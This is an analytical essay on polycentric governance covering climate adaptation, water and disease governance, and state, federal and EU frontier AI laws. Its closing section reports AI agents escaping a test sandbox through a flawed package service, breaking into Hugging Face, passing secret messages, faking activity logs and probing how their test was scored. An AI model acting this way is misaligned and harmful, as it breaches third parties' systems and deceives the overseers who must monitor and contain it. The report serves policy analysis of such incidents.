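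Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows the danger of losing shared data. Ostrom's figures on cleaner air relied on a federal network that measured fine particles in 61 metropolitan areas from 1979 to 1983. The government then stopped this monitoring and resumed it only after adopting new standards in 1997. For more than a decade, cities lacked an important way to compare their results, and no city had much reason to pay for a national network.

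Even good measurements would not settle whether a policy will work elsewhere. Schoenefeld suggests finding out which local conditions made it succeed and whether the new place shares them.

### Protection against climate damage

Biesbroek and Lesnikowski assessed climate adaptation against five features that researchers associate with polycentric governance.

| Feature | Evidence in climate adaptation |
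|---|---|
| Local action | Common in leading cities, but absent from most large cities |
| Mutual adjustment | City networks share ideas, though many partnerships are short-lived. A Dutch national programme helped several levels of government plan flood protection together |
| Experimentation | Rotterdam built public squares that store rainwater during storms. Most known examples are in leading Western cities |
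| Trust | Too few studies to draw a conclusion |
| Overarching rules | Most require a plan or an assessment, not a particular level of protection. Rules for resolving conflicts are rare |

Estimates of how common local adaptation is depend heavily on which cities researchers choose. In a survey of 350 local governments that belonged to an international environmental network, nearly three-quarters said they were working on adaptation, but governments that join such a network are probably more interested in adaptation than most. Among 200 large and medium-sized European cities, 28% had a formal adaptation plan. Araos and colleagues examined more than 400 cities with over a million people each and found no sign of adaptation initiatives in 81% of them.

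Money and authority are more likely explanations for this than free-riding, since these cities would keep most of the benefits of protecting themselves. Studies in Finland, Italy and Sweden found that where the central government did not require adaptation, local efforts often lacked the staff and funding to last. Rich cities could make up for this from their own budgets, but small towns could not. Some governments have handed responsibility for adaptation to local bodies without giving them the means to carry it out.

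Local action can also be at the wrong scale. A national flood defence system may be much more efficient than a series of town walls, and a wall that protects one town can send more water toward the next. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski criticise the slogan that "adaptation is local" because it hides such conflicts.

They nevertheless consider a mixture of central direction and local initiative very successful in the cities and countries that adopted it early. Most of their evidence for this concerns plans, laws and projects, which indicate adaptive capacity, rather than how people fared in later floods or heatwaves. They also found very few studies that tested the value of polycentric principles, and they discuss only one, Twin2Go's 2012 comparison of river basins.

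### Twenty-one municipalities in the Swiss Alps

Swiss municipalities are useful for studying why some local governments act and others do not, because they have real powers and many face similar dangers. In *What drives local climate change adaptation?*, Braunschweiger and Ingold (2023) studied 21 Alpine municipalities at risk from floods, avalanches, landslides or rockfalls. Another eight were invited but declined to take part.

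They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (fsQCA), the method behind several of the river basin studies, to test four conditions:

- a damaging natural event in the past 10 to 15 years
- long-term exposure to danger, judged mainly from official hazard maps
- a strong perception among residents that climate change puts them at risk
- an adaptation policy in the canton, the level of government above the municipality

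A municipality scored 0 for adaptation if it had done nothing, and 0.33 if it was well prepared for natural hazards but had not considered climate change. It scored 0.66 if it had explicitly dealt with climate change in some form, and 1 if it had also taken part in concrete measures. By this standard, 12 of the 21 municipalities had adapted.

Perceived risk best explained which municipalities had adapted. All nine that scored high on it had done so, compared with three of the other 12. High perceived risk was sufficient for adaptation on its own (consistency 0.968, coverage 0.812). Recent damaging events were nearly necessary but not sufficient. Innertkirchen, for example, had high exposure and a recent event, but its residents were not worried and it had not adapted.

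The published scores for Diemtigen and Lauterbrunnen are inconsistent. The list of cases gives both low scores for perceived risk, and Braunschweiger and Ingold discuss them as exceptions, but the main analysis treats them as having high perceived risk. With the low scores, the consistency of the main result hardly changes and its coverage falls to about 0.76. The consistency of the reverse finding, that low perceived risk is sufficient for a municipality not to adapt, falls from 0.78 to about 0.74, just below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set.

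Cantonal policies seemed to make surprisingly little difference.

| Canton | Adaptation policy | Municipalities studied | Municipalities that had adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valais | None published | 6 | 5 |
| Bern | A preparatory report with policy directions | 9 | 3 |
| Grisons | A full climate strategy | 6 | 4 |

Higher levels of government are still important. Engineering firms in a federally funded programme approached Diemtigen and proposed a project. Lauterbrunnen was a test site for a federal research institute, and the canton paid for most of the protective work in Bregaglia. Outside money and expertise may matter more than a written strategy.

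Worry and action probably influence each other. In 2017 a landslide in Bregaglia killed eight people and caused 41 million francs of damage, yet a few years later residents did not feel particularly threatened by climate change. The main reason may have been the extensive protection built after the disaster. A municipality that protects itself well could therefore score low on perceived risk.

Braunschweiger and Ingold also used the same interviews to judge whether a municipality had adapted and, in part, how worried its residents were. An official who cares about climate change might overestimate both. Because the municipalities all belong to the same federal system, the study can help explain which local governments use their freedom to adapt, but not whether a more centralised country would have protected them better.

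### The American federal retreat

Since January 2025, the United States has been a test of whether a polycentric system can withstand the loss of a major decision centre. That month, President Donald Trump began withdrawing the country from the Paris Agreement. In July, Congress cut short many clean energy tax credits.

The EPA then repealed most of the main federal rules on greenhouse gases. According to *Trump's Climate Rollbacks Will Keep US Emissions Higher for Longer* (Hirji, Roston and Pike, 2026), the agency ended its climate standards for cars and trucks in February 2026 and withdrew the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for those rules. In September it removed requirements that fossil-fuel power plants control their emissions.

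States and cities kept many of their climate policies and powers. California extended its emissions trading system to 2045 in September 2025. A group of north-eastern states kept running the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants, although Pennsylvania abandoned its stalled attempt to take part. Cities kept their powers over planning, public transport and, in many places, building standards. None of these governments needed the president's consent to continue, which is the kind of safeguard that advocates of polycentric governance expect.

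Vehicle standards were much more vulnerable. Federal law generally bars states from setting their own, but it lets California do so with federal permission and lets other states copy California's rules. Kellner and colleagues cited these rules as an example of how federal inaction can encourage states to innovate. In June 2025, however, Congress and the president revoked the permission for California's plan to phase out sales of new petrol cars. This was pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. States can often work around federal inaction, but pre-emption is much harder to work around.

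The states also could not easily replace federal money and information. They cannot offer a credit against federal taxes, and their rules do not apply in states that want no climate policy. Federal cuts can also reduce the information available to other countries. Carbon Brief's *United States Archives* include a May 2026 report that American aid cuts could close EM-DAT, an international disaster database. Researchers and governments in many countries may use such a database independently, but they could all lose it if one funder withdraws.

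Early emissions figures are mixed. NPR's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in US climate pollution* (2026) reported that the United States was the only major economy whose greenhouse gas emissions rose dramatically in 2025. The repeal of the vehicle and power plant rules came in 2026, so it cannot have caused much of that increase. Canary Media's *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* reported that power sector emissions were on track to fall in 2026 despite record electricity demand and federal support for coal. Renewable energy also kept growing. State policies may have helped, but so may cheaper technology and changes in fuel prices.

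The larger effects will probably come later. The EPA itself estimated that repealing the power plant rule would add 533 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2040. The think tank Energy Innovation estimated that the federal changes together could raise American emissions in 2040 by about 1 billion tonnes, roughly 2% of the world's current annual greenhouse gas emissions. Hirji and colleagues reported that the rollbacks had helped set back American emissions cuts by about a decade.

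The states thus preserved many of their own policies but did not make up for the lost federal ones. Other countries provided a further safeguard, since no other major economy's emissions rose as sharply in 2025. But one year is too short to rule out that governments will gradually weaken their pledges because the United States, the world's second-largest emitter, has abandoned its own.

### Whether many small efforts add up

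The strongest criticism of polycentric climate policy is that rising emissions elsewhere can cancel out local cuts. If governments responsible for 40% of the world's emissions cut them by half while emissions everywhere else rose by a third, the first group's emissions would fall from 40 units to 20, the second group's would rise from 60 to 80, and the world total would still be 100. The first group could have hundreds of successful local policies without reducing that total. According to the United Nations report that NPR covered, the planet was still heading for catastrophic warming.

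Defenders of polycentric governance reply that central direction has its own problems. *The Continuing Case for a Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, which extends Ostrom's argument, lists six advantages over central direction by national governments, including competition and cooperation among decision-makers and greater public legitimacy. This defence is hard to reconcile with the evidence that local efforts do better when national governments set targets and provide money, but it is more convincing as an argument against giving one level of government all the authority.

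A better defence is that some policies have effects far outside the places that adopt them. Early government subsidies for solar panels and batteries helped manufacturers cut their costs, which made these products cheaper for everyone. *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (Mobir, Movalia et al., 2026) reported that renewables made up 86% of the power capacity added worldwide in 2025, and that one in four new cars sold was electric. A country can now choose solar power because it is cheap, without having to trust other countries to cut their emissions.

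This kind of progress owes more to large national subsidies and industrial policies than to pledges by individual cities. It reduces emissions only when clean energy replaces fossil fuels instead of just meeting new demand. According to Carbon Brief, the growth of AI had pushed American investment in fossil-fuel power above China's by May 2026. Heavy industry, aviation and shipping have been harder to clean up, and several of these industries compete across borders, where leakage is most likely. In these industries, common international rules would add the most to what separate governments can do.

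## What the published studies show together

Researchers have studied polycentric governance in education, shipping, wildfire, water, reef and climate policy. In 2023, Baldwin and colleagues published the broadest attempt to combine this work and explain why such systems perform well in some cases and badly in others. They found evidence for most of the benefits and drawbacks that theory predicts, but little evidence about when each is likely to occur.

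### How the review counted its evidence

Baldwin and colleagues searched a database of academic journals for "polycentric governance" and found 283 articles from 2006 to 2020. A second search of five journals for "polycentricity" brought the total to 302. After they removed book chapters, conference papers, predictive models and other work without new evidence, 179 articles remained. Many of those mentioned polycentric governance only to frame a topic or recommend a policy, so the most detailed analysis covers 112 articles.

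Baldwin and colleagues had planned to record the causes and effects that each article studied and compare them systematically. They could not do this because many articles did not make clear what they were treating as cause and effect. Instead, they summarised the findings that authors stressed in their discussions and conclusions.

| Predicted effect | Studies that reported it | Complications |
|---|---|---|
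| **Benefits** | | |
| Rules that fit local conditions | At least 3 | Benefits were sometimes only partial |
| Experimentation and learning | Nearly a dozen | At least 5 studies noted that this is not automatic |
| Resilience to shocks | Several | It depended on coordination and exchange of information |
| Results the public accepts | Several | It depended on enough local involvement |
| Easier to find trustworthy partners | None directly | Some studies found that trust grew among participants |
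| A growing stock of past solutions | None | |
| **Costs** | | |
| High transaction costs | At least 12 | Other studies found savings from combining official expertise with local knowledge |
| Weak accountability | At least 8 | It depended on how new bodies fitted into existing ones |
| Exclusion of marginalised groups | At least 7 | The risk was greater when outsiders proposed the new bodies |
| Capture by powerful interests | At least 4 | At least 2 studies suggested that polycentric governance can help prevent it |
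| Complexity or vetoes that protect the status quo | Several | One study suggested that having many institutions could help break a stalemate |
| Harm that spreads between forums | At least 2 | |
| Hidden or intractable conflict | None | |

These are counts of authors' conclusions and don't measure the size of any effect. A study in which officials complained about long meetings and one in which a dispute delayed a flood barrier for ten years would each add one to the total for transaction costs. Subtracting the count of costs from the count of benefits would therefore be meaningless.

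An effect with a low count is not necessarily rare, because most of the studies did not set out to test these effects. Capture by powerful interests, for example, may have a count of four because few researchers looked for it.

Some of the studies also overlap. Two of the papers on resilience use the same Twin2Go scores, and two of the papers on public acceptance are about the same Swiss dam. (In one passage, Baldwin and colleagues mistakenly describe the Twin2Go river basins as forests.) The same article can also appear as evidence for and against polycentric governance. Carlisle and Gruby's 2018 study of marine governance, for example, appears as evidence both of local fit and of the exclusion of local communities.

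### Why the record cannot settle the question

Most studies covered two years or less, which is a serious problem for assessing adaptation. That is long enough to see a new rule but often too short to see how it performs in the next drought. In West Basin, near Los Angeles, a researcher would have seen only delay in 1950 but a working agreement to cut pumping in 1955.

Studies that cover ten years or more have become more common, and they can be much more informative than shorter ones. Baldwin and colleagues cite Barnett and Anderies's comparison of two lobster fisheries. In Maine, fishers could change their rules after seeing the results. In Nova Scotia, where this kind of feedback was weaker, the governance system declined. The power to revise a rule may therefore matter as much as the number of bodies that make rules.

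Only 33 of the studies stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. Researchers often considered local conditions, such as a lack of money, only afterwards, to explain why a system had performed badly. In a 2017 review of 36 papers on environmental governance, Thiel had already named constitutional rules and the nature of the problem as neglected subjects.

The few studies that examined the nature of the problem suggest that it affects how well polycentric governance adapts. One found that polycentric governance adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices. Another found that it worked well when policies at different levels of government conflicted, but less well for problems that crossed boundaries between governments at the same level. The second result fits Pasadena's experience with smog.

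Europe and North America supplied the most cases. Researchers also tend to choose interesting cases, such as famous successes or notorious failures, over ordinary water districts. Koebele, Méndez-Barrientos and Lubell (2024) make a similar complaint about research on collective learning in environmental governance, much of which focuses on places where learning occurred. Such research can show what those places had in common, but not whether places that failed to learn had the same features.

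Definitions of polycentric governance also differ, and only some include effective coordination. The search may have missed studies of very similar arrangements that don't use the term. It also left out some of the best long-term evidence, such as Blomquist's book on the groundwater basins of southern California, which is older than the articles in the sample.

The most important gap is the shortage of comparisons with capable central governments. At least a dozen studies linked polycentric governance to high transaction costs, but a central ministry also spends time and money gathering information, negotiating with local interests and enforcing its decisions. The number of studies does not establish which system has higher transaction costs. Weak accountability and capture also occur under central governments, so finding them in polycentric systems does not establish that they are worse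 there.

More recent reviews are narrower and have not filled this gap. Kellner and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on cutting emissions but did not assess how well polycentric governance performs. *Assessing the State and Efficacy of Climate Governance Research and Practice* (Rudnick, Heikkila, Koebele and colleagues, 2025) reviewed climate governance in one region, California's Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. The researchers found a mostly polycentric system with a strong ability to learn and innovate, but also bitter conflicts and large differences in power, which contributed to what could feel like "governance gridlock". They note that researchers have traditionally expected central authorities to respond faster to extreme events, and that it is hard to isolate how much any form of governance reduces the effects of climate change.

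### Surveys of people who attend many forums

The Delta is also one of the main sites for a series of surveys by Mark Lubell, an environmental policy researcher at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues. They study forums, which are settings where people from different organisations meet repeatedly to negotiate over shared problems. A forum can be as small as a meeting of a few municipal stormwater programmes or as large as a council that hundreds of organisations attend. They call the whole system an "ecology of games", because the same people take part in many forums and a decision in one can affect the others.

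*Transaction Costs and the Perceived Effectiveness of Complex Institutional Systems* (Mewhirter, Lubell and colleagues, 2017) used surveys from California's Delta, Tampa Bay in Florida and the Paraná River delta in Argentina. The sample included 388 people around Tampa Bay and 319 in California, roughly a third of those invited in each place. Respondents named more than 330 forums around Tampa Bay and about 270 in California, which suggests how much there is to coordinate.

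People generally gave forums higher ratings if they understood the science, knew the other participants, and took part often and in many forums. The importance of each factor varied by region. Forums also did better when participants thought they were solving a shared problem instead of dividing a fixed resource. Mewhirter and colleagues advised newer systems to start with frequent meetings so that people could learn one another's preferences, and older systems to invest more in science.

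Frequent meetings have a drawback, however, because people can attend only so many. In both Florida and California, participants tended to think a forum did more to improve water management if its members attended often, but less if those members were also busy in other forums. A reform that strengthens one forum could therefore weaken others that share its members. The surveys cannot confirm this, because people may also spend less time on forums that were already working badly.

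Lubell, Mewhirter and Berardo (2020), in *The Origins of Conflict in Polycentric Governance Systems*, used surveys from the same three regions and found more conflict in forums with large and diverse memberships, among participants concerned with "hot-button issues", and in regions with a long history of conflict. The finding about diverse memberships is awkward for the theory, which expects diverse participants to improve learning by bringing in new ideas. *Conflict-Contagion* argues that people's experience of conflict in one forum affects how they behave in others.

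More recent work in the Delta has examined learning directly. In 2021, researchers from three universities surveyed people involved in the region's science, according to UC Davis' *Contributions to adaptive management*. Lubell, Pozzi and colleagues (2025) analysed the Delta's network of scientists, agencies and forums as a polycentric system in *Learning in polycentric governance*. Summarising the results, Heikkila (2025) reported that participants saw learning and adaptation in the Delta, but more in planning than in "doing", that is, more adaptive capacity than adaptation. Both structure and process helped explain how much learning people perceived, but process might be more important. Heikkila warned reformers not to assume that a new structure will fix a bad process.

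The people who learn most may be unable to act on what they know, and Flint was an extreme case of this. In *Knowledge is not power*, Rittelmeyer, Lubell and colleagues (2025) found that executives' incentives, resources and position made them less likely to learn than specialist staff. The specialists formed communities around particular issues but did not have the power to decide.

The main weakness of the forum surveys is that they measure opinions. Participants can be satisfied with a forum while water quality declines, and those who have spent a lot of time on it have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. *Polycentric governance systems perceived impact on learning (2023)*, a study of lake organisations in three states, has the same limitation. It concluded that polycentric governance helps people learn and experiment, and that different structures may suit different problems.

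### Infectious disease in the Eastern Cape

The 2023 review counted Evan Lieberman's *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa* (2011) among its studies on weak accountability. Lieberman studied HIV/AIDS and other infectious diseases in the Eastern Cape, using a survey of local councillors, interviews in four municipalities and a national survey of citizens.

In some areas, the municipality and the province ran separate clinics. This duplicated services and caused disputes over money, because the provincial clinics were usually better funded. Municipalities had little tax revenue and relied on higher levels of government, so they struggled to hire permanent staff and keep programmes going. Non-governmental organisations complained about the time they spent on reports for foreign donors such as PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme.

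Lieberman, in *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?*, reports that South Africans overwhelmingly saw HIV/AIDS as mainly the national government's responsibility, although the provinces had the leading role in health. Donors and civil society groups also did much of the work, but fewer than 20% of Eastern Cape residents considered them appropriate authorities. A voter who blamed the national government for a badly run clinic might have blamed the wrong body.

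Lieberman argues that governments often mistake coordination, which is a goal, for a method. Rival organisations will not start cooperating when a policy requires it unless they have strong incentives and face penalties for breaking their commitments. This is a good criticism of the advice to combine dispersed authority with coordination, which is easy to give but leaves officials with little idea of what to do.

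Lieberman's study is good evidence that shared responsibility weakened service delivery, but it did not estimate how many infections or deaths resulted. Lieberman called the study exploratory and did not identify a better structure. *Governance structure affects transboundary disease management under alternative objectives* applies the familiar trade-off between local fit and coordination to diseases that cross borders.

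Central control had also gone badly wrong in South Africa, where the national government restricted access to a drug that reduces the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. The independent Constitutional Court corrected this mistake in 2002 by ordering the government to remove the restrictions, although overlapping health authorities later interfered with one another's work.

### The water, reef and climate cases side by side

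The cases in the table differ in almost every respect, including how researchers measured success. The last column rates the evidence that the way decision centres worked together affected the result.

| Case | Change faced | Coordination | Who caught errors | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater near Los Angeles | Falling water levels and seawater in wells | Slow bargaining, then court-enforced limits and a district covering two basins | State engineers and water users | Pumping fell and water levels partly recovered, with help from imported water | Fairly strong that the new rules reduced pumping, but weak on whether a central authority would have done worse |
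| Twin2Go's river basins | A changing climate | Good in the basins with the best scores | Not part of the comparison | More advanced responses to climate change, but no clear link to healthier rivers | Weak to moderate, from one survey in which experts scored both governance and performance |
| Likii River, Kenya | More people and less regular rain | Users' association under a national authority | Water users, though project committees paid little attention to household flows | Less conflict, but unequal and sometimes unreliable supply | Moderate on conflict and weak on water supply |
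| Great Barrier Reef | Fishing, pollution, coastal building and warming seas | Effective for the 2004 rezoning, weaker across decision-making venues by 2015 | Scientists, campaigners and UNESCO | A third of the park closed to fishing, followed by weaker legal protection | Strong on changes in rules, weak on how they affected the reef |
| Flint | A switch to corrosive river water | Agencies deferred to one another | Residents, an EPA scientist, university researchers and a hospital doctor | The city returned to safer water after almost 18 months | Strong on how deference delayed action, weaker on whether fewer agencies would have acted sooner |
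| Climate policy | Rising emissions and the American federal retreat | Voluntary national pledges and city networks, with few penalties | Researchers and national reviews, where data exist | Many state policies survived, but global emissions remain far too high | Moderate on which policies survived, weak on how much local action cut emissions |

The clearest improvements came where an organization had jurisdiction over most of the problem and could make decisions that bound people who disagreed, as in the Los Angeles basins and the rezoning of the reef. Flint is an important exception, because several agencies had enough power but did not use it. In Flint and on the reef, many of the people who noticed the problem had no authority to fix it.

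Six cases with such different measures cannot show how often either pattern occurs. They include some of the field's best-known successes and failures, so they are probably more dramatic than a random selection.

### A study that could do better

Baldwin and colleagues propose that future studies record the context, how the decision centres operate, the outcomes, and how those outcomes lead people to change the system. This would make cases easier to compare. But to find out whether polycentric governance causes better adaptation, researchers would also need to study a reform that reaches some places before others.

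Suppose a country plans to create local water authorities in 60 river basins. Each authority would set its own rules and raise its own money, under a national law and courts that settle disputes. The government cannot create them all at once, so it draws lots to choose 20 basins to start immediately, 20 after four years and 20 after eight. An independent team has already measured river flows and household water supplies in all 60 for several years. The researchers publish their predictions before the first authority opens.

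If a drought comes in the sixth year, 40 basins will have the new system and 20 the old one. Suppose the share of days when household taps fail rises by 8 percentage points in the reformed basins (from 6% to 14%) and by 16 in the others (from 8% to 24%). Because the government chose the basins by lot, the 8-point difference between these increases would be good evidence that the reform helped households cope with the drought, provided the difference was too large to be due to chance.

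The reform might work only because it brought new money and staff. To test this, the government could give another group of basins the same resources under a stronger national agency. This would compare a working polycentric system with a working central one, which most of the research has not done. The researchers should also score coordination separately from decentralisation, as Bilalova and colleagues did.

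Such a study would be difficult to run. Governments rarely assign authority at random, and the drought might strike only a few basins or none. Managers in a basin still waiting for its reform might copy a neighbouring basin's rules, which would make the reform look less effective than it was. Saving water in one basin could also leave less water for another, so the team would have to measure effects across basin boundaries.

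Researchers can sometimes use a staggered reform that a government introduced for its own reasons, but they need to check that the places it reached early and late were changing in similar ways beforehand. California's 2014 groundwater law, for example, required plans from the most severely overdrawn basins by 2020 and from most other basins it covered by 2022. That gap is short. The basins in the worst condition also had to go first, so researchers making a simple comparison could mistake those basins' earlier problems for an effect of the law.

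## State, federal and European rules for AI

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on the most powerful AI models since 2024, while the US federal government has tried to stop states from passing their own. There is enough evidence to trace which lawmakers borrowed from which. The system within the United States is polycentric because states have their own authority and federal courts can settle their disputes with the federal government. No court has authority over both California and the EU, but many companies must obey the laws of both.

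The state laws cover frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. The EU's AI Act applies more widely, to general-purpose models, and adds duties for those powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Companies can follow an EU code of practice to show they comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

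| Provision | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and review it every year | Nearly the same as California's | Assess and reduce a wider range of risks, including large-scale manipulation |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Deadlines depend on how serious the incident is |
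| Outside audits | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | The act does not require them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, found that they broadly agree on how to govern a model. Under all nine, companies assess risks, try to reduce them, and follow and publish a safety plan. They disagree mostly about scope. The EU covers smaller models and more kinds of harm, while the American bills concentrate on catastrophes, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

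The penalties also differ widely. A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million. The law firm O'Melveny puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same sum.

### What New York copied from California

California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Newsom then commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stressed transparency and endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53 drew on its recommendations, according to a California State Senate press release. Amendments added more of these recommendations, including a duty to disclose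 when a model passes certain capability levels, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers change it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. In March 2026 she signed the amended version, which replaced much of the text with California's. For example, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill applied to models that took a huge amount of computing to train and cost more than $100 million, but the final law uses California's definition.

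New York certainly copied SB 53, but SB 53 was not yet a proven success. It had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed New York's amended law. Making rules match so that companies can follow them more easily is a reasonable motive for copying, but it is different from learning what works. Colorado copied Berkeley's solar financing scheme at an equally early stage.

The laws also all draw on ideas that came earlier from the companies themselves. CSIS found that stricter proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice passed. Anthropic published a model framework for legislators, and 20 companies had made similar voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. If the companies overlooked something in deciding what makes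 a good safety plan, several governments may now have overlooked it too.

Because states could legislate separately, a requirement for outside audits became law in one state after two others had dropped it. California's lawmakers added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York's lawmakers also dropped it, after fierce opposition. Illinois then adopted it in a 2026 law, SB 315.

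It will be much harder to find out whether audits work. Unlike the districts in most policy experiments, these states regulate the same few companies. If OpenAI hires an auditor because Illinois requires one, people in California and New York benefit too. A researcher comparing the three states would therefore find no difference, even if the audit had prevented a disaster.

### The dispute over pre-emption

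In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate rejected it in July. States went ahead with new bills, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as focusing more on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047.

CSIS reports that President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would pre-empt existing and future state laws.

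A bipartisan House draft in June offered more in return for overriding state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of four leading developers twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

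The executive order did not itself repeal any state law. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move toward pre-emption since the order. Congress had not passed a national law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Democrats are due to control both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could also produce a federal standard.

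One argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with many. When California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, a software trade association objected that they would add to "regulatory fragmentation", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The relevant cost is what a company that already complies with one law must spend to comply with a second or third. That extra cost should be small where New York has adopted California's wording. New York's new AI office can also accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, as Davis Polk notes, and California has a similar provision. The cost would grow if many more states wrote conflicting rules.

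Harm that crosses state borders is a better reason for national action. An accident in a San Francisco AI laboratory can damage computers anywhere, so the safety of people in every state depends on the most careless developer and its regulator. This risk justifies a national minimum standard, but not a ban on stricter state rules.

Governments also differ in their expertise. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to evaluate their models before release. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services. That office can hire specialists, but it would be wasteful for fifty states to compete for the same few people.

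Supporters of state laws reply that the federal government has already had its chance to regulate AI. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. The White House considered a compulsory review of such models but settled in June for a voluntary one. That same month, it showed that it could act firmly by using export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

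State laws can also produce evidence that could inform a later national law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's SB 53 on these grounds. Governments may lock in bad rules by acting early or act too late if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose how they manage risk and gives officials some means of checking. This argument is strongest if the disclosures reach someone who uses them.

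Both sides have argued for uniform rules. SB 53 itself bars California's cities and counties from passing their own new rules for frontier developers, according to LegiPlex. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but after its own models attacked another company, it asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Two weeks later, it also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements.

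### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, in an isolated network called a sandbox. The network's only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages.

The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

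| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Published details of the breach |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Announced that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | California's Office of Emergency Services | Told lawmakers that SB 53 did not require a report |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups | Published an investigation of the agents' behaviour |
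| By mid-October | European Commission | Reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |
| December 4 | European Commission | Was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg |

California's new law did not apply because it defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury caused by loss of control of a model or by its theft or alteration. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it exempts evaluations.

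New York adopted several of California's definitions, so its law may have the same gap. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, but that makes no difference for incidents the definitions exclude.

The METR investigation contributed most to public knowledge of what the agents did. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had said the models thought Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

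But OpenAI gave the investigators access voluntarily and set the terms. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. METR could therefore explain how the agents had behaved much better than how the company had acted.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The complaint relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. It also discloses that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

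California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has the same problem, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet tested the state's claims.

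The European inquiries have added little to the public record so far. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the heaviest fines of the three laws would not apply to an incident like this one. The Commission also has a practical reason for its interest, because Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

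### Many inquiries into one company

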